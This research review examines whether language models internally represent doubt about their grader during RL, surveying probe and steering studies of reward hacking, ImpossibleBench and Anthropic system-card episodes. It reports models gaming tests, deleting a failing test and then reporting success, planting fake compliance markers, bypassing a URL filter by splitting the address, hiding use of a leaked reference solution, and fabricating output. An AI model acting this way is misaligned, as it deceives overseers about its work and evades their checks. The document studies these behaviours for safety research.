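In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied reputations that a model had already learned from its training data. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B screenshots of news articles that were identical except for the outlet's name at the top, and asked whether the source was credible. The log-odds of "yes" over "no" ranged from +6.3 for the *New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*, and the ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings.

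A linear probe could predict these log-odds for outlets that were not in its training data, and it was most accurate at layer 19. Copying activations from the run on one screenshot into the run on another began to transfer the judgment at about the same depth. Steering along the direction they found reduced the outlet's influence over the article's content by 41 percent, and it also worked on outlets that had not been used to find the direction.

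This is good evidence that a model can represent a source's credibility and use it. However, the representation concerns famous names, and the prompt asked about credibility directly. A model has no reputation to recall for a grader that is new to it. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) is even less direct evidence about graders, since it compares activations on stories that differ in how trustworthy they seem, and the stories are not feedback on anything the model did.

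Li and colleagues' results suggest that reliability learned in context may be harder to find than reputation. They tried to increase the weight of a belief based on a short record by adding the average difference in activations between records of 64 tosses and records of 8. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record then had a weight of 3 to 5, compared with 17 for a real long record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it had a weight of 2 to 3, compared with 21. Copying the activations from the last few positions of a long record also failed to increase the weight.

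They propose that the models keep no running count of their evidence and instead reread the text whenever they need it. If trust in a source works the same way, a model could act on a source's record without storing a reliability estimate at any one token. A probe on the final token might then find nothing, while attention from the verdict back to the source's past errors might show a clear pattern. This is a guess, because their result concerns the amount of evidence rather than the honesty of a source, and adding an average difference is only one way to intervene on a network.

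A probe could also succeed by relying on surface cues. Liao and Cao first trained one to separate high-credibility from low-credibility outlets. It was perfect at every layer, including the first, where the model has barely begun to process the image, because it had learned to recognize the outlets' names. In an experiment with stated accuracy rates, a probe could similarly learn to distinguish "95" from "55". The point game described earlier avoids this because the model has to infer reliability from verified records. Its test set should also include sources whose records look different from those in the training set but imply the same reliability.

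## Knowing that the evaluator will accept a wrong answer

A model that knowingly cheats on its tests has information that its program is wrong and that the tests will pass it anyway. Together, these facts are a good reason to doubt the resulting score. Beigi and colleagues looked for both kinds of information in coding models while training them on faulty tests, so their study is the most direct evidence so far on doubt about a training reward.

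### Training on tests with known weaknesses

The researchers trained seven open models with GRPO on about 3,200 competition programming tasks, and used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct for most of the analysis. The tests that set the reward were incomplete and had three deliberate weaknesses, each letting a program pass without solving the task. The models saw only the problem statement. During training, the pass rate on these proxy tests rose to 86 percent. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent around step 100 and then fell to 12 percent, while hacks grew to about 65 percent of programs.

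Beigi and colleagues propose that such training first teaches a model to reason about its grader, and that hacking follows. They call this capability PRIME, short for proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation, and measure three parts of it:

- Judging correctness: does the model assess whether a program solves the task?
- Predicting acceptance: does it predict what the tests will accept or reject?
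- Explaining the gap: does it identify a specific way for a program to pass the tests without solving the task?

The researchers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They showed each checkpoint the same tasks with the same finished programs and asked it a question about each ability. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 5. In an audit that counted scores of 4 and 5 as high, the two judges agreed with each other on 94 percent of labels and with human labels on 92 percent.

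| | Training step at which it appears in answers | Training step at which it appears in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting acceptance | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining the gap | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25 percent at two evaluations in a row, began only at step 164.

A combined score measured the share of a fixed set of hacks on which the model's answers to all three questions scored at least 4. It passed 0.35 at step 124 and levelled off near 0.77. The score also helped predict hacking. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5 percent but a high combined score had a hack rate of 37 percent twenty steps later. The later rate was 25 percent for checkpoints that were already hacking 15 to 30 percent of the time but had a low score, and 5 percent for those where both the initial hack rate and the score were low. These comparisons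 don't control for the training step, and checkpoints with a high score tend to come later in training, so part of the difference may be due to timing.

About a third of the explanations of exploits that the model gave when questioned directly were missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving the problems. The model may have already worked them out without writing them down, or the questions may have led it to work them out.

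Models that can explain an exploit don't always use it. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did little of either, with a combined score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8 percent. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score among the models in this comparison, 0.82, but hacked only 48 percent of the time. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training reduced its hacking without removing its knowledge of the exploits.

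Across checkpoints, the combined score also correlated at 0.87 with the rate of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. This correlation could arise simply because both rose during training, although the score rose about 45 steps earlier.

### Directions for the three abilities

To look for the abilities in the activations, Beigi and colleagues took the checkpoint at step 200 and recorded its activations at the last token of each question, before it wrote any of its answer. The model then answered, and the judges scored the answer as before. For each ability and each layer, the direction is a difference of means:

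v = (average h where the answer scored 4 or 5) − (average h where it scored 0 or 1)

They then froze these directions and applied them to the other checkpoints, using the same tasks and programs.

On held-out examples, the directions predicted which answers would score at least 4. The AUROC was 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting acceptance and 0.85 for explaining the gap. When the test examples used a kind of exploit absent from the fitting data, the AUROCs fell to 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81. Directions fitted to shuffled labels stayed near chance. The signals therefore don't depend on recognizing one particular kind of exploit, although all the exploits targeted software tests.

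Removing all three directions while the model worked lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. The model's coding accuracy on tasks without a faulty evaluator barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction for coding success lowered that accuracy to 0.44. This is good evidence that the three directions, or something overlapping with them, affect what the model does while it writes programs.

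However, the intervention didn't make the model more honest. It also led to fewer honest but narrow solutions and more ordinary failures. Adding the three directions increased hacking, but a model that doubted its reward more should check its score or rely on it less. The directions behave more like practical knowledge of how to satisfy the tests than like distrust of them.

### Changing the reward during training

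At step 180, the hack rate was 40 percent and the combined score was 0.74. Beigi and colleagues copied the model at this point and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling it about the change.

The researchers repaired two of the tests' three weaknesses for three of the copies. After 60 steps, 49 to 61 percent of each copy's programs exploited the remaining weakness. The model's ability to explain that weakness rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the weakness did. This is the study's best evidence that a model's knowledge of exploits adapts to its current grader.

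Beigi and colleagues trained another copy on the complete tests, which stood in for the intended reward. Its hack rate fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent, but its combined score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, they switched back to the faulty tests, and the hack rate returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The quick return suggests the model had kept its knowledge of the exploits. But a remaining tendency to hack could also speed up the return. If 3 percent of answers are still hacks, a group of eight answers contains at least one hack about 22 percent of the time, so the optimizer soon has a hack to reinforce. Hacks that worked were presumably much rarer early in the original training.

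The table compares the combined score with whether each new reward would wrongly accept the fixed set of hacks, all of which fail the complete tests.

| Reward after step 180 | Would it be wrong about the fixed hacks? | Combined score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original faulty tests | Yes | 0.78 |
| Same tests, all three weaknesses repaired | Mostly not | 0.73 |
| Complete tests | No | 0.71 |
| A random number from 0 to 1 | Usually | Falling toward 0.15 |

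The combined score stayed high under everything except random rewards. A measure of doubt about the current reward should instead be high under the original tests and the random rewards, and low under the repaired and complete tests. The questions explain much of this difference, because they are about what "a limited proxy evaluator" would accept and don't mention the tests now in use. A model can keep giving the same correct answers to them after its own tests have improved.

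### Why random rewards lowered the score

Under random rewards, the combined score fell from 0.74 toward 0.15 over 70 steps, and 4 to 7 percent of programs resembled hacks. Beigi and colleagues conclude that a consistent reward preserves the capability, even if that reward is accurate, and that the capability fades when the reward is inconsistent.

The decline is better described as a loss of knowledge about how a program can fool a test than as growing doubt about whether the rewards make sense. The policy never sees its rewards in this kind of training, and a model that did know its rewards were random would have no reason to forget this knowledge.

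The loss still needs an explanation, because random rewards favor no answer on average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a coin flip decides each reward in GRPO, an answer's advantage is symmetric around zero. The average advantage is also zero when the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, because every answer in a group has the same chance of a high reward.

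Individual updates are not zero, though, and their effects can accumulate. GRPO also clips its updates, which limits the benefit of changing a token's probability in a single update. Chen and colleagues show that when rewards are random, clipping gives the model no useful information about which answers are right but does make its outputs less varied. So GRPO can change a model systematically even when the rewards contain no information.

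The result also depends on the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports training two checkpoints of one model on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 percentage points in math accuracy, while the earlier one gained 0.6. In the most extreme of its 16 runs, the later checkpoint went from 13.5 to 80 percent. A change under random rewards is therefore hard to attribute to the rewards alone.

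Many GRPO recipes also penalize the model for moving too far from the original model. Under random rewards, only that penalty would move the model in a consistent direction, back toward the original, which had not yet learned about exploits. This would fit a decline that stops near the earlier baseline, but Beigi and colleagues don't report whether they used such a penalty. Random updates might also have made the model worse at writing clear answers, which would lower its scores on all three questions.

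A constant reward would be a useful control, because only the penalty could then change the model. If the combined score fell just as quickly, the incoherent rewards would not be the cause. A test of general code review at the end of training would show whether the model had lost its knowledge of faulty tests in particular or had become worse at discussing code in general.

Even if coherence does matter, the model need not estimate it. Training favors preserving program-analysis skills whenever the reward depends on what a program does. Random rewards don't have this effect, so the skills could fade simply because nothing maintains them.

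### Describing the gap and doubting the reward

The labels' names are misleading. An answer scores high on judging correctness if it assesses the program clearly and specifically, whether it calls the program right or wrong. A confident explanation of why a hack solves the task could therefore score 5, and this probably happened. Correctness judgments crossed the threshold at step 27, but at step 40 the model's reasoning still treated 82 percent of the fixed hacks as correct solutions and described the output as wrong in only 11 percent of cases. By step 200 the figures were 14 and 74 percent.

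Likewise, an answer that explains in detail why the tests would reject a program can score 5 for predicting acceptance. So subtracting the projection for judging correctness from the projection for predicting acceptance does not estimate how likely the reward is to be wrong. Finding directions for "the grader will accept this" and "this is correct" would require labels based on the verdict itself, ideally checked against the actual test results.

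The combined score is less vulnerable to this problem, because a model can hardly explain how a program passes without solving the task and also say that it solves the task. But the score covers only hacks, so a model that described a loophole in every program would get a perfect score. Researchers would also need to measure how often the model describes a nonexistent loophole in an honest program. The wording of the question, which mentions a limited evaluator, could encourage this error.

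Labels from a model's answers can also miss information that its activations contain. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" every time it was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A linear probe trained on other kinds of argument still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The coding model that called hacks correct at step 40 may therefore already have had information that they were incorrect. Labels from the complete tests could reveal this information, which labels from the model's own answers would hide.

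Correctness probes trained on accurate labels have limits too. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tried 576 combinations of method, prompt, data and model in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026). The best prompt and token position changed from one benchmark to another. They also suspected that the difference of means was picking up incidental features such as coding style, so they built pairs of programs that differed only in a bug. On one benchmark, a direction fitted to these pairs accurately separated the correct programs from the buggy ones but did not help rank programs that models had written. A correctness direction found with one question may therefore not work while a model is solving a problem.

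Beigi and colleagues fitted the directions at step 200, after hacking had become common. If an earlier checkpoint represented the same judgment along a different direction, the frozen direction would miss it. They also tracked the average projection over all the programs. That average could rise because the model's activations shifted overall, even if the model got no better at telling the programs apart.

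*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) somewhat eases the worry that directions change during RL. It compared directions built from ordinary sentences in smaller models before and after RL, and their cosine similarity was at least 0.99. But these directions represented general concepts that the models already had, and the direction for a newly learned skill might change more.

Wu and Tang also measured activations from the models' own coding attempts, which is closer to the moment of decision than a question about a finished program. They trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and allowed them to rewrite the function that tested their code. To find a "shortcut" direction, they used 60 pairs of sentences on topics other than coding. In one pair, a metric rewards closing support tickets, and the speaker plans to close them without fixing anything in one sentence and to fix the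 underlying problem in the other.

The shortcut direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated were only weakly associated with hacking. Models therefore seem to have information about a shortcut while they are taking it. But both speakers in the ticket example know what the metric rewards and differ in what they plan to do about it. The shortcut direction may represent the plan, or it may respond to the rewritten test function in the model's own output.

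Some early attempts also show that a model can interfere with a grader without expecting an undeserved pass. In the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but kept real checks, which their own programs then failed.

These studies show that models can recognize a gap between a test and a task, and that related information affects their behavior. Neither Beigi and colleagues nor Wu and Tang measured whether any signal changes with the chance of a wrong reward while the model is acting. The four tests for a representation of doubt require that measurement.

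### When the tests reject correct work

Every example so far has involved a grader that is too generous. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the tests can instead reject correct answers. The paper takes existing coding tasks and changes their tests to contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of one test, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that expects a different result. There are 103 short programming problems and 349 tasks from real software projects, each in both versions.

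They instructed the models to follow the specification when it disagreed with the tests, and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, but the passes differ. The table shows the possible outcomes in the one-off version.

| What the model does | Result | Is the result wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a correct program | Rejected | Yes, it is too low |
| Writes a special case to match the bad test | Accepted | Yes, it is too high |
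| Writes a correct program and corrects the bad test | Accepted | The program deserves to pass, but the edit breaks a rule |

A model that corrects the bad test has broken its instructions, but it may have understood the feedback correctly. A probe trained to separate cheating runs from other runs would group this model with one that wrote a special case to pass the test. Researchers who want to detect a model's doubt about its reward should label separately whether the model cheated and whether the rejection was deserved.

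In one example from the study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty check in a test file and correctly explained why the check could not hold in Python. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to stop a program from using outdated option names, but found a test that required the program to favor an outdated name. Opus reinterpreted the task to fit the test, writing code to match and justifying it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say they can't tell whether Opus had misunderstood the task or was making up an excuse.

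GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off software tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off short problems. Models that cheated often may still have been able to see the fault, since a stricter prompt reduced cheating on the conflicting short problems. The loose prompt told the models to implement the specification, pass all tests and leave the tests alone. The strict prompt told them to look for flawed tests and to stop and explain if they found any. With the strict prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent, and o3's fell from more than 85 percent to 33 percent.

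Letting the models end a task by flagging it for human attention also reduced cheating. On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original tasks, whose tests were sound, dropped relatively little, so the models were not flagging everything. This is good behavioral evidence that some models can distinguish faulty feedback from sound feedback. However, the instruction about flagging, like the strict prompt, mentions the possibility of an error, so it may have caused the models to check for one.

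### Steering models away from cheating

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, tests whether changing a model's activations can reduce cheating on ImpossibleBench. It finds a "cheating direction" by contrasting activations and subtracts it at several layers, either only while the model processes the prompt or also while the model writes.

| | Cheating rate | Rate of legitimate solutions |
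|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| Steering on the prompt only | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Steering throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% |

With 103 tasks, the cheating rates correspond to about eight tasks without steering, four with steering on the prompt alone, and one with steering throughout. Steering on the prompt alone cut both cheating and legitimate solutions by about half, so the direction may affect the model's general ability to pass tests. Steering throughout was more selective, cutting cheating by almost 90% and legitimate solutions by about 40%.

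The pattern changed on a subset of tasks where the model was especially likely to cheat. With steering on the prompt, the model never cheated and solved 31.3 percent of tasks legitimately, while with steering throughout, it cheated on 6.3 percent and solved 50 percent legitimately. Those percentages would fit a subset of only 16 tasks, and if so, the difference in cheating is a single task.

The effect of steering on the prompt alone suggests that, before a model writes anything, its reading of the task already influences whether it will cheat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* supports this with different tasks. Steering prompt activations gave a better combination of low hacking and high accuracy than steering response activations, and swapping prompt activations between models could transfer or reduce hacking. The end of the prompt is therefore a sensible place to look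 for doubt about a grader, if the prompt contains enough information to justify that doubt.

Neither result shows that the relevant information is about faulty feedback. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a more revealing experiment. The researchers had models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that went well or badly, and used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as a direction for a task going badly. None of the stories involved cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, the projection onto this direction rose over the ten turns before the model first edited a test and fell sharply afterwards, much as the activation of Claude's desperation vector did in Anthropic's examples.

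On one conflicting task, Qwen cheated in 97 percent of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction reduced the rate to 39 percent. The model still recognized that the tests contradicted each other. In runs where it didn't cheat, 99 percent of its replies to a rejection pointed out the contradiction, and it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of attempts. On another task, adding the direction raised the cheating rate from 41 to 87 percent, and the model identified the contradiction just as often.

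Qwen's detection of faulty feedback therefore changed little, while its cheating changed a great deal. A monitor for doubt about the reward could flag both honest and dishonest runs. Subtracting a direction for impossible tasks, which might seem closer to doubt, reduced cheating only to 80 percent, little better than the 83 percent Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues got by subtracting a direction for nostalgia.

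At twice the moderate steering strength, Qwen never cheated, but it also lost most of its awareness of the contradiction. It mentioned the contradiction in only 10 percent of its replies to a rejection, and in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed just after reading that they had failed. Measuring only cheating would have made the steering look completely successful.

These findings have limits. The steering results for Qwen come from two tasks, and the moderate steering dose was about ten times the rise that occurs naturally before a hack. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat. The measure of awareness comes from what Qwen wrote, not from a probe.

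ImpossibleBench would be a good source of data for such a probe. Researchers could run a correct program against the altered tests and an incorrect one against the original tests. The model would see a rejection in both cases, but only the first would be undeserved. They could then record the activations at the rejection, before the model decides whether to cheat, and label each case by whether the tests were altered. A probe that separated the two cases on new tasks, including tasks where the model goes on to behave honestly, would detect something much closer to doubt about the reward than any direction described above.

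## Awareness of being graded in frontier models

In most experiments on faulty tests, researchers ask the model about a grader or show it the grader's verdicts. A language model in ordinary training usually gets neither, so it has to infer that a grader exists and what the grader will accept. Anthropic has found signs of such inferences in the activations of its most capable Claude models during training, though what the models wrote usually showed none.

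Grader awareness is a model's representation that something will score its output, whether or not the model says so. Anthropic distinguishes a nominal form, in which the model only notes that a grader exists, from an exploitative form, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

A model with nominal awareness can still trust the grader completely. Exploitative awareness is more informative, because a model has little reason to manage the grader's impression unless doing so can raise its score without improving the work. It therefore implies that what the grader rewards differs, at least slightly, from what the task requires. The score may still be right, since a coding agent that adds a summary to reassure the grader may also have fixed the bug.

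### Two episodes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two training episodes in which the model's activations seemed to contain reasoning, absent from its text, about a grader. The researchers read the activations with SAEs and an activation verbalizer, the half of an NLA that turns an activation into text.

In the first episode, the model wrote a script with macros even though the instructions ruled out macros, Python and scripts. It put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top. The verbalizer described the activations on that line as a "compliance marker" and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". It also produced guesses about how the grader worked, including that the grader "likely checks Open XML restrictions", although the model's own text never mentioned grading.

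In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test that had been passing, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed but did not mention the deletion. The system prompt mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so the model presumably knew that something would grade it, but it never wrote about grading. The verbalizer found reasoning about a grader on roughly 10 percent of the tokens.

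The descriptions from these episodes have different implications for whether the model expected a wrong score.

| Description of the activations | What it suggests about the grader |
|---|---|
| "grading will check this" | A grader exists and will look at the deletion |
| "penalized for deleting tests" | The grader may catch the violation, and the low score would then be deserved |
| "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" | A checker may accept work that breaks the instructions |

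Only the last of these resembles doubt about the reward. The worry about a penalty is closer to trust in the grader, since the model seems to expect the grader to notice what it did. A monitor that counted every mention of a grader would treat doubt and trust alike.

Anthropic did not test whether the grader awareness affected the model's behavior in either episode. The SAEs only partly supported the verbalizer's descriptions. One feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active as the model deleted the tests, and others suggested that the model represented the action as possibly illegal or harmful, but no feature represented a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because its descriptions mentioned grading on so many tokens, and suspected that the SAEs were too small to have learned the concept.

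### Actions that the model represents as transgressions

The rule-breaking feature is one of several pieces of evidence that Claude models represent some of their actions as improper while taking them. In another episode, Anthropic told Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active.

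The model submitted the leaked number and widened the confidence interval around it, writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so. This example is more convincing than a single reading of the features because they appeared when the model's situation changed, not whenever the text concerned databases.

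The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) draws the same general conclusion about a later model. The two names refer to one set of weights with different safeguards. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and its activations indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

Breaking a rule is different from earning a wrong score. In one case, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a task that needed figures from a public web address, but the system prompt forbade direct internet access. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the model split the address into fragments and tried again. Its visible reasoning described this as checking whether the network was reachable, while an NLA described a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

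In another case, a coding agent found a finished reference solution in the project's Git history, where the task had not forbidden it to look. The agent used the solution, justified its choices as ordinary engineering, and didn't mention the solution in its final report. While the agent was justifying its choices, the NLA described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and "not just 'matching the grader'".

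The first agent broke a rule but may have had the right answer, while the second broke no stated rule but probably got a score it hadn't earned. An internal representation of doubt about the reward should be active in the second case but need not be in the first. Anthropic did not make this comparison, and its automated search had selected the examples as concerning. The probe that flagged the Git case was, unexpectedly, a boredom probe.

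A third case had no reference solution or filter. Mythos 5 described an image in detail although the conversation contained only a placeholder for it, and the NLA output repeatedly described the model as fabricating. The signal here concerns whether the model's statement is true. To doubt a good score, a model would also need information about whether the grader would believe the description.

### How common grader awareness is in training

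The two Mythos Preview episodes show that grader awareness can occur, but not how often. For Mythos 5, Anthropic measured how often it occurred across many coding environments (the sets of tasks and graders used in RL). These measurements come from a version of the model other than the final one, and the differences between the two could affect the results.

Anthropic first sorted the environments by their risk of grader hacking, which it defines as exploiting a grader that is itself a model. The sorting depended on the kinds of prompts and objectives in each environment. The researchers then took these steps:

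1. They picked 50 random tokens from the text the model wrote in each episode and ran an NLA on the activations at those tokens.
2. They judged whether each description mentioned a grader.
3. They gave a Claude model a summary of the environment and the episode, the descriptions that mentioned a grader and the text around them. It decided whether the episode showed unverbalized grader awareness, and whether that awareness was nominal or exploitative.

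Both forms were much more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative form occurred almost only there. Most of the awareness was nominal. Anthropic shows the rates in charts but doesn't state them in the text. In a company blog post about the card, Digital Applied (2026) reports some hidden awareness in about 24 percent of high-risk episodes and the exploitative form in 6 percent. These secondhand figures are only a rough guide.

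Højmark and colleagues report an earlier, lower figure from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of that model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled RL episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. The two studies used different methods and mixes of tasks, so the figures can't show that awareness has grown from one model to the next.

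Awareness of being graded grew within a single training run. Anthropic compared snapshots of the model in the high-risk environments, using the NLA to measure nominal and exploitative awareness. It also used a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning and looked for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task, such as a style rule nobody had given the model. All three measures rose, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did.

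This growth is relevant to the argument that training on a proxy gives a model no reason to represent whether its reward is legitimate. Predicting the grader can raise the score in environments where a model-based grader is easy to satisfy, and signs that the model was predicting a grader increased where doing so was most likely to help. If anything, the larger rise in nominal awareness suggests that the model mostly became better at recognizing when it was in training. The finding doesn't show that it came to regard its scores as wrong.

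If a model doubted its reward, we would also expect the signal to be higher where graders are easier to fool. But the high-risk environments differ from the others in other ways too. They reward behavior, such as how the model presents its work, and their prompts come from a different distribution. A model could represent the two sets separately simply because the tasks look different. The experiment proposed earlier, with two test suites, would avoid this problem because both suites could grade the same kind of task.

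### How far to trust the text descriptions

An NLA can invent details, and Anthropic cautions that a description by itself shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. This concern is especially serious for grader awareness, because RL episodes are often recognizable as RL episodes. An NLA that receives an activation from a tidy, artificial coding task might write "grader" because such tasks usually have graders, even if the model didn't use the idea.

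Sampling 50 tokens per episode makes any such error more likely to appear. If each token independently had a 1 percent chance of producing a false mention of a grader, about 39 percent of episodes (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would contain at least one. The second judgment by a Claude model should remove some of these false mentions, but that model also reads a description of the environment, which may make a grader seem more plausible.

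To check the NLA's judgments, Anthropic built simple probes from pairs of sentences. It took the activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code in a training episode:" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:". Other versions of the first sentence added that a grader would judge the code's correctness or its style, or that the code used a style that exploits a judging model. Anthropic then measured how closely the activations from the coding episodes aligned with each difference, using the same 50 tokens per episode.

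The activations aligned more closely in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, they also aligned more closely in the episodes the NLA marked as aware. The second comparison is better evidence because it is less affected by differences between the two sets of environments.

Anthropic again found nothing with SAEs. It suggests that its SAEs lack the relevant features or that its labeling method misses them, and that either could happen because being graded is an idea made up of several simpler ones.

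The best tests of NLA readings concern evaluation awareness, the suspicion that a conversation is a test instead of real use. This is a related idea, but a model can expect a grader without suspecting that the task is fake. Nobody can observe what the model really believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect the belief in Claude Opus 4.6 and checked whether the readings moved as expected:

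- Readings of awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. On ordinary coding sessions the rate was 2 in 50, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations.
- Steering toward evaluation awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate.
- Rewriting prompts to be more realistic gave equal or lower rates on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise.

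The method can also miss awareness that the model expresses in writing. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected this awareness. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the written remark showed no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend comparing rates between conditions rather than treating a rate of 20 percent as a 20 percent belief that the model is being tested.

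Anthropic later compared three measures of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5: NLA readings, probes, and asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation was artificial. Each measure separated tests from real use and rose for more suspicious scenarios, but the correlations between them were positive and small. The measures may capture different aspects of awareness, or some may be mostly noise.

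There is one causal test of an NLA's description of grader awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the other half of the NLA to turn both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two activations at that one token made odd answers much more common, and did so more than adding a random direction did.

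The edit changed a statement about the reward without asking for an odd number, and the answer changed accordingly. This is better evidence than a plausible description. However, the setup is fragile. The share of even answers depended on the size of the stated reward and on small details of the prompt, and the experiment could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface. The prompt also stated the reward, whereas a model in ordinary training has to infer it.

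The same researchers used NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that may have come closer to doubting its grader. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about a study of 52 biases shared by reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. When an automated auditor got the model to display one of the biases, the NLA often described the behavior as an instance of "known reward model biases". A model that represented a specific error in its grader, and represented its current answer as exploiting that error, would be very close to doubting its reward.

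However, it's hard to be sure that the activations contained the representation. The NLA started as a copy of the same model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study. It might have recognized chocolate in a recipe and added the explanation itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA could in principle infer more than an activation contains. A useful check would be to train an NLA from a copy that had not been trained on the documents, then see whether its output still mentioned biased graders.

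### Suppressing grader awareness

Anthropic also tested whether grader awareness affects behavior, which it had not done for Mythos Preview. The researchers built three steering vectors from pairs of sentences like those used to build the probes. One compared writing code with writing code in training for a grade. Another compared writing code with exploiting a judging model, and the third compared writing code with using a style that explicitly exploits a judging model. While the model worked on tasks from the high-risk environments, the researchers steered it away from grader awareness at every layer, at a strength too low to noticeably damage its writing.

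Steering away from grader awareness made three habits less common in what the model wrote to users: flagging minor choices as judgment calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the instructions. It also lowered the part of the reward that depends on behavior, most of all with the vector for a style that exploits a judge. The content and implementation of the solutions changed little.

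The drop in reward suggests that the model uses information about its grader to earn a higher score. The habits are harmless, but Anthropic notes that it isn't obvious they are desirable. If they aren't, some of the reward for them was undeserved. However, a model can predict what a grader likes without doubting the score it receives.

The steering vectors might also have been acting on style alone. The vector with the largest effect came from a sentence containing the words "style" and "exploits", so subtracting it might make the writing plainer. Plainer writing would have fewer declarations of virtue and so score lower with a judge that rewards them, even if the model had no representation of a judge. As a control, Anthropic used a vector from two sentences about a train arriving at or leaving a station, which tests whether steering in general has an effect but not whether a change of style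 does. A stricter control would compare plain code with code in a showy style that nobody will grade.

Anthropic reports in the card that one of its evaluation-awareness vectors may also make the model friendlier and more conversational, a problem that Aranguri and Bloom found earlier. Some of the unrelated control vectors also changed misaligned behavior about as much as the most effective evaluation-awareness vector did. A steering effect is therefore easier to interpret when the results from several vectors for the same concept agree, as they did for the three grader-awareness vectors, though two of those three share much of their wording.

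If grader awareness produces habits in training, the habits might fade once the model is deployed and that awareness is gone. Anthropic found little grader awareness in coding sessions from its internal use of the model. To test whether the look of the training tasks caused grader awareness, the researchers rewrote some user requests to be more realistic and replaced parts of the surrounding software with those used in deployment. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly.

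So other features of the prompts must trigger the habits too, not only grader awareness. Anthropic found no serious increase in misaligned behavior when it suppressed the awareness, and it doesn't consider the results a cause for concern about the model's values. It does recommend monitoring grader awareness, in case the awareness limits how well trained behavior carries over to real use. Anthropic did not run the opposite experiment, steering toward grader awareness to see whether the model cheats more, which would be more informative about doubt.

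### Automated graders and human graders

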